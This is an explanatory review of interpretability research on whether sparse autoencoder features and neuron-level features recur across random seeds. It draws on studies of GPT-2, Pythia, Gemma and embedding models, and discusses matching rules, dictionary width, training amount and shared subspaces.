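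To compare network seeds, researchers train several networks from different seeds and look for the same features in each. To compare tool seeds, they train several SAEs from different starting weights on the same layer of one trained network. Only the first comparison can show whether networks converge, because in the second all the disagreement comes from the SAEs.

The random seeds used to train SAEs still matter, because they limit how much agreement can be measured between networks. Suppose two networks contain exactly the same features, and an SAE finds each feature with probability $q$, independently in every run. A feature found by an SAE on one network will then be found by an SAE on the other with probability $q$, the same rate as for two SAEs on a single network. If SAEs on different networks shared 40% of their features and SAEs on one network shared 50%, the networks would therefore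 have about 80% (40/50) of their detectable features in common.

### Single units in networks trained from different seeds

Single neurons can be compared without an SAE. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to correlate the activity of every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and most belonged to a small number of families.

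In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) compared pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, up to 32 times the usual width. They reordered one network's units to match the other's as well as possible. The correlation that remained hardly changed with width, although random differences might be expected to average out in wider networks. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Untrained filters may match easily because so many of them respond to broad properties such as brightness, which is what Chen and Bonner found in the shared dimensions of untrained networks. The weaker match after training therefore need not mean that training destroys shared features.

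Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights whether or not they share units, so successful weight averaging is weaker evidence of shared units than earlier work suggested. That work reordered the units of two wide networks to match, averaged their weights, and found that the averaged network lost little accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering the units, and even when one of the two networks is random.

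Even if different seeds lead to different units, the choice of units seems to matter. The same team randomly rotated the activity of a trained convolutional network just before the nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the next layer, and so on. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

Because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, rotating the values it receives can prevent the next layer from linearly reading out a value it needs. Suppose a layer's two units receive $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ on four inputs, and the next layer needs the first unit's output after the ReLU, which is 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rotating these values by 45 degrees before the ReLU changes the outputs to $(0.71,0.71)$, $(0,0.71)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0.71,0)$. Any linear readout that gives 0 on the last three inputs then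 also gives 0 on the first.

So a network depends on its own axes, but another network can do equally well with different ones. When Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of frozen copies of the first network's two earliest blocks, the units in the two networks' later layers matched much better. This held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Much of the difference between axes in later layers therefore seems to come from arbitrary differences in earlier layers.

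### SAE features in different networks

SAEs might find shared features that are hard to see in single units. Longon and colleagues found that latents matched better than single units across image classifiers that differed only in their seed, though the gain depended on the layer. Evidence from language is less direct. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Because the two models' directions lie in different spaces, Peng and colleagues matched latents by how strongly their activity correlated over the same texts. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features included mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trigonometric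 half-angle identities.

The shared features are strikingly specific, given that the two models come from different developers. But we can't treat 8% as the share of features the models have in common without knowing how well two SAEs of that size agree when trained on the same model.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

The most thorough study of tool seeds is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept the 64 most active for each token. All 96 were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

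Each latent has a decoder direction, the fixed vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Take a latent with direction $e_i$ in one SAE, and let $e_j^{(k)}$ be the directions in the $k$-th of the $N=95$ others. Its reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

the fraction of other SAEs that contain a similar direction. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be about 0.14. It is also far from identity: half of the squared length of a latent's direction can lie outside its match.

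The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They report 52% stable and 10% unstable latents in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another that appears to use the same setup. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

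To test whether the unstable latents matter, they switched off random sets of $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), but switching off four times as many more than compensates for this. They then replaced GPT-2's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Switching off unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or the predictions, while switching off far fewer stable ones did much more harm. GPT-2's later layers had no chance to adapt, which makes the small effect more convincing.

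The two groups also respond to different things, judging by descriptions that a language model wrote for each latent. Among latents whose description predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 identified a latent's group correctly 88% of the time in a test of 100 latents.

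### A shared subspace without shared axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that an unstable latent is one of many ways to describe something real, rather than an accident of training. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although together they spanned a similar subspace in each run.

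The SAE learns the plane, but the axes it learns within it are more or less arbitrary, because any three directions 120 degrees apart can produce every point in the plane with non-negative weights. A dictionary with the true 20 directions would sometimes need one active latent where the three-direction dictionary needs two, but an SAE with latents to spare gains little from using fewer active latents.

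It is less certain that the same thing happens in GPT-2. Its unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than equally large sets of stable ones, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 against about 620. The main subspace from one seed also captures the unstable directions of other seeds almost as well as its own. But this overlap is weak evidence by itself, because 450 dimensions is more than half of the layer, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of an unrelated vector.

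Better evidence comes from a linear classifier that distinguishes unstable directions from all the others. It did about as well on another SAE as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every direction unstable. The unstable directions therefore lie in a recognisable region that different runs share. The paper concedes that this doesn't prove that every unstable direction results from an arbitrary choice of axes.

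### Why published figures run from under 4% to over 90%

Other studies that compare SAEs trained with different random seeds report very different amounts of agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found under 4% in three small language models, some with part of their weights removed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found under 2% in Pythia-70M by a strict test. All three studies used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to count a feature as shared.

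| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | One-to-one, decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | One-to-one, decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any similar decoder direction | about 75% |
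| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Similar decoder direction | under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | under 2% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 9,216 to 18,432 | Each is the other's nearest, decoder | 1.1% to 3.9% |

Dictionary width explains part of the spread. In the embedding model, widening the SAE's dictionary raised the number of matched latents from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 but lowered their share, because the number of unmatched latents grew faster. But a wider dictionary doesn't always lower the share of reproducible features. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary raised the stable share from 34% to 39%, while in layer 7 of Pythia-160M it raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%.

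The matching rule can matter even more. When Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a similar decoder direction in another run, but only 1.7% passed the strict test, in which the encoder direction must also match that of the same partner. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what it adds. Two latents can therefore add nearly the same vector in response to different inputs, and someone describing them from those inputs would call them different features. Requiring one-to-one partners mattered much less, and in GPT-2 it left the set of matched latents almost unchanged.

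Raising the threshold lowers the stable share in every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tried. The threshold can't explain the differences in the table, though, because it is 0.7 for every entry.

The amount of training is a likely cause of the gap between 75% in GPT-2 and a few per cent in other models at similar widths. Neither width nor the matching rule explains it. Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens, compared with a billion in the GPT-2 study, and their main runs repeated each token dozens of times. Their SAEs left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained in the intact models, compared with 11% in GPT-2. An SAE that has learned so little may still be more similar to its random starting point than to the network.

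Another result from the same study suggests the same thing. In Gemma 3, SAEs on an intact model and on a copy with a fifth of its weights pruned matched on 73% to 84% of latents, while SAEs with different seeds on the intact model matched on under 3%. The SAEs on the intact and pruned models shared a seed, which could explain the contrast that Borobia and colleagues take as proof that features survive pruning. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, latents that training barely changed would match regardless of what the networks contained. This would also explain the paper's most surprising finding, that rarely active latents survived pruning best, because those latents get the fewest updates. Comparisons of SAE features between networks should therefore use a different seed for each SAE.

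### Which features ought to recur

Peng and colleagues offer a theory that predicts both the agreement and its decline with width. They assume that a model's activity is a sum of "atomic" features, of which at most $K$ are active at once, and that no small group of feature directions is close to redundant. If $B$ is the matrix of directions, this means that

$$\lVert Bv\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert$$

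for some fixed $\gamma>0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. They prove that if the data also contain a rich enough mix of every combination of $K$ features, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activity exactly. Any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

Real SAEs are smaller than the full dictionary and only approximate. For these, the theory guarantees that an SAE with $m$ latents finds every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

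$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the features for which the SAE has no room. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the sum is proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, so the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. That number grows with width, but as a share of the dictionary it shrinks. With $\alpha=2$, an SAE 64 times as wide is guaranteed eight times as many features. Between 512 and 32,768 latents, the number that matched across seeds in fact grew 38-fold, so the guarantee is far from tight.

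The guarantee doesn't depend on the seed, so it applies to every well-trained SAE, and any two must share at least the frequent features, even if they were trained on different data. In the embedding models, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The link to frequency also fits GPT-2, where stable latents are active more often than unstable ones. But frequent features also give an SAE more examples to learn from, so this pattern would be likely even if there were no atomic features.

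The theory also shows where agreement should fail. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition on $B$ if two features can be active together. The 20 features in the artificial plane are such a case. If the theory is right, SAEs should agree on features whose directions are well separated. Where many features share a few dimensions, SAEs should agree only on the subspace those features span.

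### Making SAEs agree

If many dictionaries fit almost equally well, an extra training criterion might lead every run to the same one, much as requiring small weights determines a single representation in a linear network. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of their Pythia-70M SAEs. They fixed the decoder directions at length 1, so the penalty affected only the encoder. Among latents still in use, the share passing the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

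At the sparsest setting, with 40 latents active at once, the number of latents in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The share that were reproducible rose from 2% to 35%, but their count rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with some 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. The high agreement among narrow SAEs on the embedding model makes their suspicion plausible.

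Other ways of enforcing sparsity also change the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs that penalise total activity instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active, but the reconstruction was worse, with 83% of the variance explained instead of 89%. An SAE that learns a threshold for each latent explained 90% of the variance with 4% unstable latents, compared with 12% for one with a fixed number of active latents at the same reconstruction quality.

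One can also pool the latents of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and initialize a new SAE with those that recur most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as an ordinary one. But during that training, some of its latents drifted towards directions that recur less often. These unstable directions must therefore help with reconstruction, even if GPT-2's predictions barely depend on any one of them.

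### Reproducible is not the same as interpretable

In GPT-2, stable latents were easier to describe. The share whose description predicted their activity without error was 4.5 times as high among stable latents as among unstable ones. But a good description is weak evidence that a feature is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the latents recurred across seeds, yet a language model's descriptions of them could still score highly.

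Reproducible latents can be hard to describe. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 latents from an ordinary SAE and 300 from a more reproducible one trained with the weight penalty. All of the first 300 received a valid description, but only 185 of the second 300 did. The researchers also tested steering by adding a latent's direction to the model's activity as it generated text and checking whether the text moved towards the described concept. Among latents with a valid description, steering worked in 6.3% of attempts without the penalty and 13.0% with it. Counting latents without a description as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8%.

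A latent that recurs across training runs can still mix several concepts. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE on gemini-embedding-2 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues explain such mixtures as a way to save space when features often occur together and the dictionary is small. In their wider SAEs, the three meanings mostly had separate latents. The same mixture would save space whatever the seed, so it may recur in every run without corresponding to any one concept.

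An agreed subspace is enough for some purposes, even without agreed axes. Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the subspace. Removing the subspace turns the activity $h$ into $h-QQ^\top h$, and replacing $Q$ by a rotated basis $QR$ gives the same result, because $QRR^\top Q^\top=QQ^\top$. Erasing information, patching it from one input to another, or training a linear classifier to detect it therefore doesn't require choosing axes. Listing or counting the concepts a network uses does require it. For example, a list of latents from the unstable region of GPT-2 would differ with every run of the SAE.

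The axes also matter wherever the network uses them. In a layer with ReLUs, a description of the subspace alone leaves out which combinations of inputs switch each unit on, and the rotation experiments show that later layers need that information. The SAEs on GPT-2, however, are applied to its residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on that sum unit by unit, so the network may have no preferred axes there for an SAE to find. Some concepts may also occupy several dimensions, and for those the subspace is the natural thing to interpret.

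All of this evidence on subspaces comes from SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network. Testing whether separately trained networks also share these subspaces would require training several SAEs on each of several networks that differ only in their seed. One could then match latents by their activity on the same texts and check whether groups of unstable latents in one network predict the corresponding groups in another better than they predict random groups of the same size.
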